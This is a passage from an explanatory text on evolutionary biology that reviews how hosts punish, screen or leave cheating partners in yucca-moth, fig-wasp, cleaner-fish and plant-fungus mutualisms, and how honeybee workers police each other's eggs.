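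Shapiro and Addicott conclude that dropping flowers may limit moth numbers but can't be the general explanation for what regulates them. Dropping flowers could still influence how moths behave, which matters more for cooperation.

Moths avoid some flowers that the plant is likely to drop. A yucca stalk opens its flowers from the bottom up, and once the lower ones have set fruit, the plant more often drops the upper ones. Jadeja and Tenhumberg put wild-caught moths on stalks of soapweed yucca in Nebraska, some with one to three fruits lower down and some with none. The moths were significantly less likely to lay eggs in the upper flowers when the stalk had fruits below. The experiment used only 18 moths, 11 of them twice, but the result is what we would expect if, over many generations, females that laid in flowers the plant dropped left fewer descendants.

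The upper flowers probably fall because developing fruits lower on the stalk take most of the resources. A moth that avoids those flowers is only protecting her eggs, so her behavior doesn't show that moths have become more restrained on the plant's behalf.

### Moths that escape the sanction

A plant that responds to wounded ovules can't punish a moth that leaves them intact. *Tegeticula cassandra*, which lives in Florida and Georgia, pollinates the same yucca species as *T. yuccasella* but lays its eggs a few tenths of a millimetre below the surface, away from the ovules. Segraves counted an average of 6.68 *T. cassandra* eggs per flower, compared with 2.92 for *T. yuccasella*.

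An average flower contains 6.68 *T. cassandra* eggs, and each larva that survives to leave the fruit eats about 15% of the fruit's seeds. If every egg produced such a larva, together they would need about 102% of the seeds, but only 5 to 11% of the eggs survive to that stage.

Segraves suspected that something other than the plant was killing the eggs, and tested two possibilities. Ants might eat eggs laid so near the surface, so she put a ring of sticky material around some flower stalks to keep ants off, but this didn't change egg survival. The eggs might also dry out, because they lack a protective outer layer that the eggs of many other moths have, so she tied mesh bags around individual flowers to make the air inside slightly moister. More *T. cassandra* eggs survived in the bags in both years. The bags made no difference to *T. yuccasella*, whose eggs lie deep inside the flower.

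Bags also change the light and wind, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate moisture, but the comparison with *T. yuccasella* still makes drying the most likely explanation. Dry air therefore seems to help limit overexploitation in this partnership, as selective dropping does elsewhere. *T. cassandra* avoids the plant's sanction by laying near the surface, but it loses eggs to drying as a result.

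Other moths descend from pollinators but no longer pollinate. The female *Tegeticula intermedia* lays her eggs in young fruits that a pollinating moth has already started. She lays in fruits that are 6 to 20 days old, which protects her offspring because the plant has nearly finished dropping flowers by then. *Tegeticula corruptrix*, another moth that lays only in fruits, usually waits more than two weeks after pollination.

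The yucca seems to have no comparable sanction against these latecomers. In some populations, *T. intermedia* larvae become so numerous that they destroy every seed in a fruit. A fruit can hold as many as 300 seeds, and an average *T. intermedia* larva eats about 26 of them, compared with 21 for a pollinator's larva.

The pollinators may suffer little from sharing fruits with *T. intermedia*. Marr and colleagues collected yucca fruits from a clearing in Tennessee for three years and used genetic markers to tell the two species' larvae apart. About a third of the fruits held both. Pollinator larvae were not lighter in any year in fruits with more *T. intermedia* larvae, and they died no more often in the two years with mortality data. Most fruits had seeds left over, so the plant bore the loss. If seeds ran short, *T. intermedia* would probably suffer more than the pollinators, because its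 larvae start feeding 5 to 15 days later.

Marr and colleagues describe two separate losses of pollination among yucca moths. Non-pollinating moths now live alongside at least 8 of the 11 pollinating species described in one group of these moths. The non-pollinating lineages are only about 1.25 million years old, while the pollinators go back at least 35 million years. We can't tell from the ages alone whether pollinating moths rarely evolve into cheats, or do so often but most of the resulting lineages die out.

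### An insect that may stop the plant dropping its fruit

*Rheum nobile*, a giant herb of the high Himalayas, shows almost the opposite of what Pellmyr and Huth saw in yuccas. Its pollinator is a fungus gnat of the genus *Bradysia*. Each flower can make only one seed, and a gnat that lays in a flower leaves one egg. The larva eats the seed, so a fruit with a surviving larva yields none.

Song, Stöcklin and colleagues (2016), in *Oviposition by mutualistic seed-consuming pollinators reduces fruit abortion*, found that the plant dropped flowers with eggs much less often than flowers without them, though one might expect the reverse. Fruits with larvae also grew larger.

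Song and colleagues found no sign that the flies were picking flowers that would have survived anyway. The flies showed no preference for any of six floral traits, and neither a flower's position nor its opening time predicted whether the plant would drop it. Extra pollen didn't explain the difference either, since flies that only fed on pollen left about as much of it on the flower as flies that also laid an egg.

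The flowers with eggs did contain more auxin, a plant hormone that promotes growth and can draw resources towards the tissue containing it. The difference appeared well before the larvae hatched, which suggests that the mother causes it when she lays. She might inject auxin or make the plant produce more. Song and colleagues didn't add auxin to flowers without eggs to see whether the plant would keep them, so the evidence for manipulation is still indirect. If the insect does manipulate the plant this way, it has taken over part of the control that a yucca uses against its moths.

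*Rheum nobile* also has less to choose from than a yucca. A yucca fruit with a few larvae can still yield many seeds, so the plant can keep fruits with few larvae and drop those with many. A *Rheum nobile* fruit has only one seed and at most one larva, so the plant has no lightly used fruits to keep.

### What happens to a fig wasp without pollen

A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp squeezes in through a small opening, losing her wings on the way, and lays eggs in some of the flowers while spreading pollen. In about half of fig species, the same fig produces both seeds and wasps, and each flower can become one seed or feed one wasp larva. The wasp's daughters mate inside the fig, then carry its pollen to another tree.

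Young fig wasps carry the tree's pollen when they leave the fig, so the tree has a reason to raise them. Yuccas don't have this reason to raise moths, because young moths leave the fruit without any pollen. Even a fig without seeds can be useful to the tree if its wasps carry pollen away.

Some fig species make so much pollen that departing wasps can hardly avoid it. Biologists call this passive pollination. In actively pollinated species, the tree makes much less pollen, and the wasps gather it with their front legs, store it in pockets on their bodies and deposit it in the next fig. This work takes 2 to 5% of a wasp's time inside the fig she pollinates, and she can skip it.

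Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, tested how much skipping pollination would harm the wasps of six Panamanian fig species, four of them actively pollinated. They opened nearly ripe figs before the female wasps had emerged and removed the pollen-bearing flowers, so the females left without pollen. They used mesh bags to keep wild wasps away from many figs on other trees, then put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each one.

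A wasp without pollen could lose offspring in two ways. The tree might drop her fig, which kills all of them, or it might keep the fig while fewer larvae reach adulthood. Jandér and Herre therefore calculated her relative fitness as

relative fitness = relative share of figs kept × relative number of offspring per kept fig

where "relative" means compared with a wasp that carried pollen. In *Ficus citrifolia*, trees kept unpollinated figs only 2.8% as often as pollinated ones, and the kept figs yielded 4.9% as many wasps. Multiplying the two gives 0.14%, so a wasp without pollen lost nearly all her offspring. In *Ficus popenoei*, she lost only a third.

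Jandér and Herre also caught wild wasps, most of them as they arrived at flowering trees, and checked them for pollen:

| Fig species | Pollination | Offspring of a wasp without pollen, compared with one carrying it | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | Active | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | Active | 16% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | Active | 44% | 1% |
| *F. popenoei* | Active | 67% | 5% |
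| *F. maxima* and *F. insipida* | Passive | No significant loss | None of 2,151 |

Among the actively pollinated species, those with weaker sanctions had more pollen-free wasps. The correlation was almost perfect (r = −0.996, on a logarithmic scale), and it held after Jandér and Herre accounted for how the wasp species were related. The passively pollinated species had no sanctions, but pollinating them also took no extra effort from the wasps.

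A correlation across four species can't show that weak sanctions caused the lack of pollen. In *F. popenoei*, pollen-free wasps could also benefit from pollen that other wasps had brought, since only about 7% of wasps were alone in their fig, compared with 52% in *F. citrifolia*. But across the four species, the share of lone wasps didn't significantly predict how many wasps lacked pollen.

It is also unclear whether the wild pollen-free wasps were cheats in the strict sense. They might have saved time or energy, or they might have failed to find any pollen. Jandér and Herre didn't know whether daughters inherit the trait or whether it benefits the wasps. The experiment shows that trees penalise wasps that arrive without pollen, and this penalty would select against any inherited cheating.

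Jandér and Herre suspect that trees do this mainly to send resources to the figs that give the most in return. Most plants drop unpollinated flowers, and fig sanctions may have evolved from that habit. Some biologists would call this saving resources rather than punishment, though the wasp loses her offspring either way.

### When several wasps share a fig

If the tree treats a whole fig as one unit, a pollen-free wasp can escape punishment by sharing a fig with wasps that carry pollen, as a non-fixing strain can in a mixed pea nodule. Sun and Wang (2019), in *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events*, tested this in the Asian fig *Ficus racemosa*. They put between one and nine wasps into some figs, either all with pollen or all without it. They put nine wasps into other figs and varied how many carried pollen.

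Dropping figs gave *F. racemosa* little protection against pollen-free wasps. As the number of wasps rose, the share of figs that the trees kept climbed quickly to 100%, whether or not the wasps had pollen. Egg-laying itself seemed to keep the figs growing. The trees therefore don't drop figs for containing too many eggs, whereas some yuccas drop flowers for that reason.

The penalty came later, as larvae died inside the figs that stayed on the tree. When a fig held a single wasp, about the same share of larvae reached adulthood whether or not the wasp carried pollen. When a fig held more wasps and none carried pollen, this share fell with every increase in their number. Larvae of pollen-carrying wasps continued to do well as the number of wasps increased.

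*Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014), an earlier study of the same species that shares some of these data, gives a somewhat different account of the dropping and concludes that it depends on pollen as well as on the number of wasps. It also finds that the deaths inside unpollinated figs fall more heavily on daughters. Losing daughters is especially harmful to the mother's reproduction because only they carry eggs to new figs.

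In the mixed figs, more larvae survived when more of the nine wasps had brought pollen. A pollen-free wasp therefore probably does better in a mixed fig than in one where no wasp brought pollen. But Sun and Wang counted offspring per fig, not per mother, so we can't tell whether pollen-free mothers lost a larger share of their larvae than the pollinators in the same fig. If both lost the same share, the sanction would fall on the pollinators too and would do little to favour them within that fig.

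### A fig that keeps its non-pollinators

In Yunnan, in southwestern China, the fig *Ficus microcarpa* hosts two closely related wasps. *Eupristina verticillata* has combs on its legs for gathering pollen and pockets for carrying it. The other species, which was unnamed when researchers described the case, has neither and lays eggs in the figs without pollinating them.

Zhang, Jandér and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of parasitism from mutualism in wasps pollinating the fig*, put either pollinating or non-pollinating wasps into figs of *Ficus microcarpa*. The trees didn't get rid of the non-pollinators by dropping their figs. *Punishment enforces cooperation in the fig-wasp mutualism* (2021), the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's account of the work, describes *F. microcarpa* as the first of 16 actively pollinated fig species in which researchers had found no such response.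 The non-pollinators also produced more daughters than the pollinators, perhaps because they spent no time or energy on pollen.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of sanctions allowed the wasps to lose the structures and behaviour for pollination. Jandér and Herre had made a similar connection in 2010, when they predicted that two other fig species, already known to host wasps that no longer pollinated, would have weak sanctions or none.

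The Yunnan case fits that prediction, but it can't show whether the tree's tolerance or the wasp's loss of pollination came first. The evidence on *F. microcarpa* is also less consistent than the Smithsonian's account suggests. Jandér and Herre list an earlier experiment on the same species, with only 23 figs, in which wasps without pollen lost about half their offspring. The loss narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The trees may vary from place to place, or a wasp that has evolved not to pollinate may do better than a pollinator that experimenters have deprived of pollen.

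If the non-pollinator does better on this tree, the wind may explain why it hasn't replaced the pollinator. Non-pollinators outnumber pollinators outside the monsoon season, but pollinators become more common when the monsoon winds blow from the west. Fig wasps can travel about 30 kilometres, so the wind may keep bringing in pollinators from elsewhere. Allen Herre, one of the researchers, described the system as "not in equilibrium". The pollinator's survival in Yunnan may depend on trees outside the area.

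### Can parasites limit the pollinators?

Punishing wasps without pollen doesn't stop a pollen-carrying wasp from laying eggs in too many flowers. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, show how serious this could be in the Australian fig *Ficus rubiginosa*. A fig has about 373 flowers and receives an average of 2.6 females, each carrying about 232 eggs. Together they bring roughly 600 eggs, enough to use every flower and leave no seeds. Yet many flowers, especially those near the fig's outer wall, do produce seeds.

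Dunn and colleagues propose that parasitic wasps help protect these outer flowers. The parasites drill through the fig's wall from outside and lay eggs in flowers that already hold a pollinator's young, which then die. The parasites can't easily reach flowers near the centre. In 64 figs from six sites, a young pollinator's risk of dying this way fell from 80% beside the wall to zero towards the centre.

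A pollinator that lays eggs near the wall is therefore likely to lose those offspring. Natural selection should favour females that spend their short lives looking for inner flowers, even when few are left. Some will die before they turn to the outer flowers, which can then become seeds.

This explanation has an advantage over one that relies on the tree alone. Pollinating wasps, like rhizobia, go through many generations for each one of their host's, so they should be able to evolve faster than a tree's defences. Parasitic wasps reproduce about as quickly as pollinators, so they could keep up.

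The parasites are also evidence against two older explanations, that pollinators can't reach the outer flowers or that those flowers are fully defended against their eggs. A parasite in an outer flower means that a pollinator had laid there first. The risk from parasites would favour laying in the centre, but Dunn and colleagues measured where larvae died and didn't measure how their mothers chose flowers, so the study doesn't show how much of the wasps' preference comes from that risk. Inner flowers may also be quicker to lay in.

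Parasites protect the tree, but the pollinators they kill can't carry its pollen. A tree may sometimes respond to parasites by dropping the whole fig. In *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism*, Lin, Di Giusto and Bain (2025) put one pollinator into each of a set of *Ficus benguetensis* figs in Taipei and added different numbers of parasitic wasps. The trees dropped 1 of 9 figs with no parasites, 1 of 13 with one, 5 of 12 with three and all 5 of those with five. The most heavily parasitised figs also fell soonest, after about 18 days.

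In all five figs, the pollinator had brought pollen but still lost all her offspring when the tree dropped the fig. Five figs are too few to establish how often trees do this in the wild.

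## When can a host choose its partner or leave it for another?

Legumes, yuccas and fig trees mostly have to deal with partners that have already moved in. A host that can reach several possible partners can also switch to a different one. How well this works depends on how many alternatives the host and its partner each have.

Biologists have studied such cases as markets since the early 1990s. In a biological market, two classes of trader exchange goods or services, and at least one class can choose whom to trade with. Members of the other class have to compete to be chosen, so the side with more alternatives gets better terms. Hammerstein and Noë, who helped introduce this idea, review work on it in *Biological trade and markets* (2016). In one experiment, researchers let a single low-ranking female vervet monkey supply her group with food, and the others groomed her more. When a second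 female could also supply food, they groomed the first one less.

Paper wasps also respond to alternatives. A subordinate female helps at another female's nest, and *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* tested whether she could go elsewhere. The researchers removed nests and released only one wasp from each. At least 24 of 32 recent joiners and 17 of 34 established subordinates moved to other nests or started new ones with other females. Subordinates foraged less for their current nest when the same researchers gave them more outside options.

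Choosing a partner beforehand and leaving it afterwards make different demands on a host. Choosing beforehand can prevent exploitation, as Bull and Rice noted, but the host needs some sign of quality to go by, which peas lack when bacteria enter their roots. Leaving requires only that the host notice bad service, but by then it has borne the loss, and it needs somewhere better to go. (Choice can also undermine itself over time, by removing the differences between partners that make choosing worthwhile.)

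The freedom to leave can also help cheats. *Game theory in biology* describes models in which a cheat exploits one partner after another, leaving each before it can respond. So it matters which side can move. In the best-studied biological market, the partner tempted to cheat stays in place and its customers travel.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) lives on coral reefs in a territory of a few cubic metres, called a cleaning station. Other fish, its clients, visit the station and hold still while it picks parasites off their skin and gills. The client is in the host's position because it supplies the food. A cleaner may have more than 2,000 interactions and eat about 1,200 parasites a day (Bshary and Noë 2003, in *Biological Markets*).

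Cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin than its parasites, and biting the mucus counts as cheating. The client usually jolts when this happens, so researchers use jolts to measure cheating. Clients with fewer parasites jolt more, which suggests that removing parasites isn't what makes them jolt.

Cleaner fish bite clients that don't react. When researchers put cleaners with an anaesthetised surgeonfish that had no parasites, most scraped at its skin even though they had prawns to eat. Motorboat noise may have a similar effect on clients. University of Exeter's *Cleaner fish* reports that cleaners at 17 of 24 stations cheated more during the noise, while clients let the cleaning go on longer than normal instead of leaving or retaliating.

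Clients' options depend largely on how far they range. Visitors have several stations within their range, while residents have only one. About 15% of client species are also predators that hunt fish of the cleaner's size. Bshary and Noë bring together observations from an Egyptian reef on how each kind of client deals with a cheating cleaner:

| Client | What it can do about a bite | What researchers saw |
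|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Swim off and use another station | Long-nosed parrotfish went to a different station next time after about 90% of bites, and after 35% of visits without a conflict |
| Resident | Chase the cleaner | Residents chased after more than 60% of bites, and at the next visit the median jolt rate was zero, compared with an average of about 5 per 100 seconds |
| Predator | Eat the cleaner | The median jolt rate was zero |

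Visitors get faster service. When a visitor and a resident asked for cleaning at the same moment, the cleaner took the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners also left a resident to serve a visitor 51 times, but left a visitor to serve a resident only once. The prospect of a bigger meal doesn't fully explain this preference, since the visitor was the smaller fish in 21 of the 66 simultaneous requests. Visitors also responded to how cleaners treated them. Parrotfish usually returned to a station that had served them, but the typical parrotfish never went straight back to one that had ignored it.

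An experiment removed any difference in the food by offering each cleaner two plastic plates with equal amounts of prawn. If the cleaner began with the "resident" plate, the experimenters withdrew the "visitor" plate, but if it began with the visitor plate, it could eat from both. In the last five trials, the typical cleaner chose the visitor plate first 80% of the time.

It is less clear that visitors get more honest service. They jolted less than residents overall, but the difference was no longer significant when Bshary and Noë compared species of similar size. Hammerstein and Noë cite Bshary's work as showing that residents get worse service, but the evidence for this is much stronger for waiting times than for bites. Residents seem to make up for having no alternatives by chasing the cleaner, which works about as well as leaving.

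Chasing takes effort, however, and a resident may have to show a new cleaner that it will chase. Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast. Residents chased these newcomers without apparent reason in 26% of interactions and fled from them in 16%. The newcomers didn't bite the residents, and in about 80% of encounters they stroked the residents with their fins the whole time, which left no time for feeding. Visitors have less need to train a cleaner because they can go elsewhere, and they and the newcomers treated each other normally from the start.

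A visitor also has to be able to leave on its own. Two visitor species sometimes arrive in large schools, and the fish then jolt about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 when they come alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even if the cleaner bites it. Having other stations within its range then does it little good.

A cleaner that bites one client can lose others too, because other clients are often watching. Clients that had seen a peaceful interaction almost always invited cleaning, while those that had seen a conflict did so only 15% of the time. In 15 of 16 client species, cleaners bit less when more visitors were nearby. Nearby residents had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, as expected if only visitors can switch to another cleaner.

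Clients can control a cleaner by chasing it, but some cleaners apparently give fairly good service without any threat of attack. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp (Ancylomenes pedersoni)* recorded 855 cheats in 1,028 cleanings, but about 60% of the cleanings had none, and no client behaved aggressively towards a shrimp.

### Fleeing and chasing in the laboratory

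Field observations can't show that a client's response causes the cleaner to improve. *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) tested whether it does, using 24 cleaners that fed from plastic plates. Each plate held prawn, which the cleaners preferred, and a mixture containing fish flakes. Eating prawn stood for biting mucus, and eating flakes stood for removing parasites. At first, 91% of the items the cleaners chose were prawn.

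Bshary and Grutter then divided the fish into three groups of eight. Fish in the first group could eat whatever they liked. When a fish in the second group ate prawn, the experimenters pulled the plate away for 60 seconds. When a fish in the third group ate prawn, they used a lever to chase it around the tank with the plate for a second or two. In both of these groups, eating a second piece of prawn ended the session.

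After six sessions, every cleaner got a plate that stayed still whatever the fish ate. The fish that had never faced a penalty typically ate only prawn until it ran out. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than they had at the start.

The experiment shows that cleaners learn from a client's response, but it doesn't show whether fleeing or chasing works better. The chased fish also lost their plate after a second piece of prawn, so they experienced both penalties. And the fleeing plate came back, whereas a real visitor may go to a rival cleaner next time.

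When a client leaves, any other cleaner feeding on it also loses its meal. This can happen to a large male cleaner working with a smaller female if she bites their client. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, gave eight such pairs a plate that disappeared as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the loss. When the plate returned 60 seconds later, females that had been chased ate less prawn and the males got more food. When a partition kept the male from chasing, the female ate as much prawn as before and he got no more food.

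This fits the strict definition of punishment in *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), in which the punisher takes a temporary loss to harm a cheat, the cheat then behaves better, and the punisher gains from the change. Eight pairs are a small sample, but the blocked chases are a good control. The male disciplines his partner because the client leaves, not to protect the client for its own sake.

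### When cleaners become scarce

If clients control cleaners partly by leaving, their control should weaken when the next cleaner is far away. Researchers were able to check this at Lizard Island, on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where cyclones struck in 2014 and 2015 and a heatwave bleached the corals in 2016. *The cognitive ecology of the cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus* (Triki, 2019) includes a study, first published in 2018, that compared the reefs before and after these events.

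The density of cleaners had fallen by 80%, while large clients had declined by somewhat more than half, so each remaining cleaner had more large clients to serve. Visitors more often had to compete with another client for a cleaner's attention, but they were less likely to swim off when the cleaner served the other client first. They had less to gain by leaving, since the next cleaner was further away and more likely to be busy.

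Cleaners from these reefs also did worse in two laboratory tests. In one, they could get more food by holding back from prawn while a second plate was present, much as a cleaner on the reef gains by behaving well in front of a waiting client. Cleaners caught before the disasters had held back in this way, but those caught afterwards adjusted their feeding to the second plate much less. In the other test, cleaners had to learn to feed first from the plate that would otherwise disappear. Most of those caught after the disasters failed to learn this within 200 trials.

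Triki thinks the cleaners had probably learned from clients that no longer left. Some were likely old enough to have known the earlier conditions, so they would have changed their behaviour within months. But the heat might have harmed their brains, or less discriminating cleaners might have survived better or settled where there was little competition. The comparison also relied on tests from as early as 2003 and included no undisturbed reef over the same period. The study measured waiting and laboratory performance, so it doesn't show that cleaners on the damaged reefs bit their clients more.

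An experiment that did measure bites found no increase. For *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand*, Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2022) removed 31 of the 66 adult cleaners from one isolated reef and left a neighbouring reef alone. A month later, the remaining cleaners were seeing large clients more often, but clients jolted no more than before. The study was small, and even the rise in visits from large clients was not statistically significant in the direct comparison with the other reef (p = 0.069). The researchers calculated that they had only a 46% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

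Cleaners may have held back from exploiting their stronger position because they were less hungry. A cleaner with fewer competitors has more parasites to eat, so it has less to gain from a bite of mucus. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with older field records and three laboratory experiments with live clients. In all of them, clients jolted less when the cleaner had recently eaten well.

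Experiments with plates gave mixed results, apparently because the temptation varied. When the flake mixture was unappealing (40% flakes), well-fed cleaners ate more prawn relative to flakes than hungry ones did. When the mixture was closer to pure prawn (10% flakes), feeding cleaners beforehand made no significant difference. A scarcity of cleaners therefore affects each one in two opposing ways. Its clients have fewer alternatives and should tolerate more, but it is also better fed. Which effect is larger depends on how much better mucus is than parasites and how quickly clients lose patience.

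### Plants and fungi that trade

Most plants can't move to find a better partner, but their roots often connect to several at once. A plant may trade with many root fungi, and each fungus with many plants, so either side can shift its trade from one partner to another.

Hammerstein and Noë describe a model in which plants and fungi divide what they give in proportion to what they get from each partner. Suppose a plant has 12 units of carbon to give. One fungus supplies 4 units of phosphate and another supplies 2, so the plant gives them 8 and 4 units of carbon, or 2 units per unit of phosphate. If the second fungus doubles its supply to 4, the plant gives each fungus 6 units of carbon, so the second gains 2 units at the first one's expense.

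In this example, a fungus with no competitors would get all 12 units however little phosphate it supplied. In the full model, too, trade persists only if each trader has enough competitors.

In 2011, Kiers and colleagues traced carbon from a small relative of alfalfa into several fungi living on its roots, and found more of it in the fungi that delivered more phosphate. They then grew roots and fungi in divided dishes, where they could control what each partner had to offer. The fungi sent more phosphate to roots that supplied more sugar, and the roots sent more carbon to fungi with more phosphate. These reciprocal rewards would let each side enforce the other's cooperation.

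Later experiments haven't always found this pattern. In 2012, Walder and colleagues reported on flax and sorghum plants that shared a fungal network. The flax supplied little of the carbon but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. The sorghum supplied far more carbon and got little in return, though its growth barely suffered, perhaps because it had carbon to spare. The fungus was clearly not giving more nutrients to the plant that supplied more carbon.

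*Forests trapped in nitrogen limitation* (2014) treats discrimination between partners as confirmed for the group of fungi that Kiers studied, but as still needing tests for ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live on the roots of many forest trees. Given the flax result, "confirmed" is too strong even for the first group. The long survival of these partnerships also doesn't prove that choice sustains them. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, trade is stable even though neither the plant nor the fungus can choose its partners.

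A trader might also improve its terms by limiting its partner's alternatives. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) models a trader that makes it harder for its partner to gather a resource for itself. The partner then needs the trade more and accepts a worse exchange rate. This can keep cooperation going where it would otherwise collapse, and the restricted partner can end up either better or worse off.

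### Letting partners sort themselves

A host that can't judge quality in advance may still be able to choose well, by setting terms that only a useful partner finds worth accepting. Economists call this screening. An insurer, for example, may not know which customers are careful, but a cheap policy that covers little will appeal mainly to those who expect few accidents. In biology, a potential partner should join a host if

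value of the reward − cost of getting in > what it could get elsewhere

Screening works if this holds for useful partners and fails for the rest. The host doesn't need to recognise either kind.

Bullhorn acacias seem to do this through their food. They house *Pseudomyrmex* ants in large hollow thorns and feed them nectar, and depend on the ants to attack animals that eat their leaves. Most ants choose food by its sucrose content, but this nectar has almost no sucrose. Hammerstein and Noë report that the acacia's own ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose, so its absence doesn't hurt them. If the nectar is worth 10 units to these ants and 3 to other species, entering takes no effort, and any ant could get 5 units elsewhere, only the acacia's ants would stay.

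A host can also make entry harder for some partners than for others. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses glowing bacteria in an organ on its underside, where their light hides its outline from predators below. A young squid has to collect these bacteria from seawater full of other species, and it protects the entrance to the organ with antibacterial defences. The glowing species resists these defences better than most. The enzyme that makes its light also interferes with one of the squid's chemical defences, so bacteria that survive well there tend to be ones that glow.

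Screening is reliable only to the extent that partners that pass the test also serve the host well. A mutant bacterium might survive the squid's defences but produce no light, and an ant that thrives on acacia nectar might not guard the leaves. Hosts that screen may therefore still need to respond to what their partners do later. The squid gets rid of dark bacteria that have settled in its light organ, though biologists don't fully understand how.

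Some ant-plants make a similar check on each shoot, which works as a module like a nodule or a fruit. Edwards and colleagues reported in 2006 that *Cordia nodosa*, an Amazonian plant that houses ants in hollow swellings on its shoots, tends to abandon shoots whose leaves the ants have failed to defend. The ants lose the housing on those shoots, so their colony has less room to grow.

An acacia that houses ants is less able to go without its partner. Its leaves lack the alkaloids that other acacias use against plant-eaters, presumably because a tree already defended by ants gained little by making them. The tree now depends on the ants for protection, just as they depend on it for nectar. If it drove out a poor colony, it would have only weak defences until another arrived.

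## How do members of an insect colony police one another?

Honeybee workers control each other, mainly by eating each other's eggs. Their colony has no host that feeds the others and can cut them off. The queen lays nearly all the eggs, but she can't watch all of the tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters.

Worker honeybees can't mate, but they have ovaries. In bees, wasps and ants, an unfertilised egg normally develops into a male, so a worker can have sons without mating, though very few succeed. Ratnieks's lecture slides, *Male Production*, describe how Visscher measured this in 1989 using a gene for pale body colour. In the colonies Visscher set up, all the queen's sons were pale and half of any workers' sons were dark. A count of several thousand males showed that about one in a thousand was a worker's son.

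### Sons, brothers and nephews

Female bees have two sets of genes, one from each parent, while males have a single set from their mother. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he carries a copy of any given gene of hers.

A worker's son receives half of her genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her brother, a son of the queen, can share only the half of her genes that came from the queen, and he has an even chance of carrying each of those, so her relatedness to him is 0.25.

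A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter, so full sisters have identical genes from their father and share half of those from their mother. This makes their relatedness 3/4. Half-sisters share only genes from their mother, so their relatedness is 1/4. A son receives half of his mother's genes, which halves these figures to 3/8 for a full sister's son and 1/8 for a half-sister's.

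If the queen has mated equally with n males, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/n. The average relatedness to another worker's son is then

(1/n × 3/8) + (1 − 1/n) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to a brother | Average relatedness to another worker's son | Gain from raising a brother in his place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
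| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.1375 | 0.1125 |

When the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker gains by eating another worker's egg if one of the queen's eggs replaces it. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989, *Worker policing in the honeybee*). But each worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other male in the colony, so she would gain both by laying eggs and by eating everyone else's.

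Biologists worked out this argument before anyone had seen honeybees police one another. Starr raised the idea in 1984 and Ratnieks developed the mathematics in 1988, so later experiments tested a prediction.

### How fast the eggs disappear

Ratnieks and Visscher took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They used forceps to place both kinds in drone cells, where bees raise males, and put the comb into another colony that had a queen. All 15 colonies they tested discriminated against the worker-laid eggs. Many of these eggs were gone within an hour, and almost all within a day.

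The bees also destroyed many of the queen's eggs. In experiments of this type, workers remove about 98% of worker-laid eggs and 50% of queen-laid ones, according to Kärcher and Ratnieks's *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014). If workers made that many mistakes in an ordinary hive, policing would destroy about half of the queen's eggs. Kärcher and Ratnieks therefore left queen-laid eggs where the queen had put them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed only 9.6% of those in drone cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells. The queen also refilled most of the emptied cells within three days. Much of the earlier loss probably came from handling the eggs and putting them in unrelated colonies.

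Moving eggs between hives doesn't show how often workers in a normal colony try to lay. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured this using an enzyme that comes in several forms. In the four colonies, the queen had one form and most of her workers had a second form as well. A fresh egg contains only its mother's enzyme, so any egg with the second form must have come from a worker.

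Workers had laid 2.75% of the male eggs in combs left for two hours, but only 0.29% in combs left for 16 hours, after a correction for workers whose eggs looked like the queen's. In a separate test, half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared in about 27 minutes. Visscher estimated from these figures that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, although the data fit anything from 4% to 14%. Only about 0.01% of the workers, or three or four bees in a colony of this size, lay them.

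Policing must slow down as eggs get older, because practically none would have hatched if workers had kept removing them at the same rate for all three days. Workers also don't discriminate against each other's larvae, so an egg that hatches has escaped policing.

### Does policing deter workers from laying?

Eating a worker's egg doesn't harm the worker, and she can lay another. A cleaner fish learns to bite less after a client chases it, but egg-eating would deter laying mainly over many generations. A worker that lays eggs does less work for the colony. If other workers eat nearly all her eggs, the colony still loses that work and she gains almost nothing from laying. Natural selection should then favour workers that don't lay eggs.

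To judge whether this has happened, we need to know how many workers would lay without policing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate this by comparing two effects of one more worker switching from work to laying. Some of the colony's males are now her sons, but the colony raises fewer young overall. In a large colony, the two effects balance when the share of workers laying is

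(1 − R) / (1 + R)

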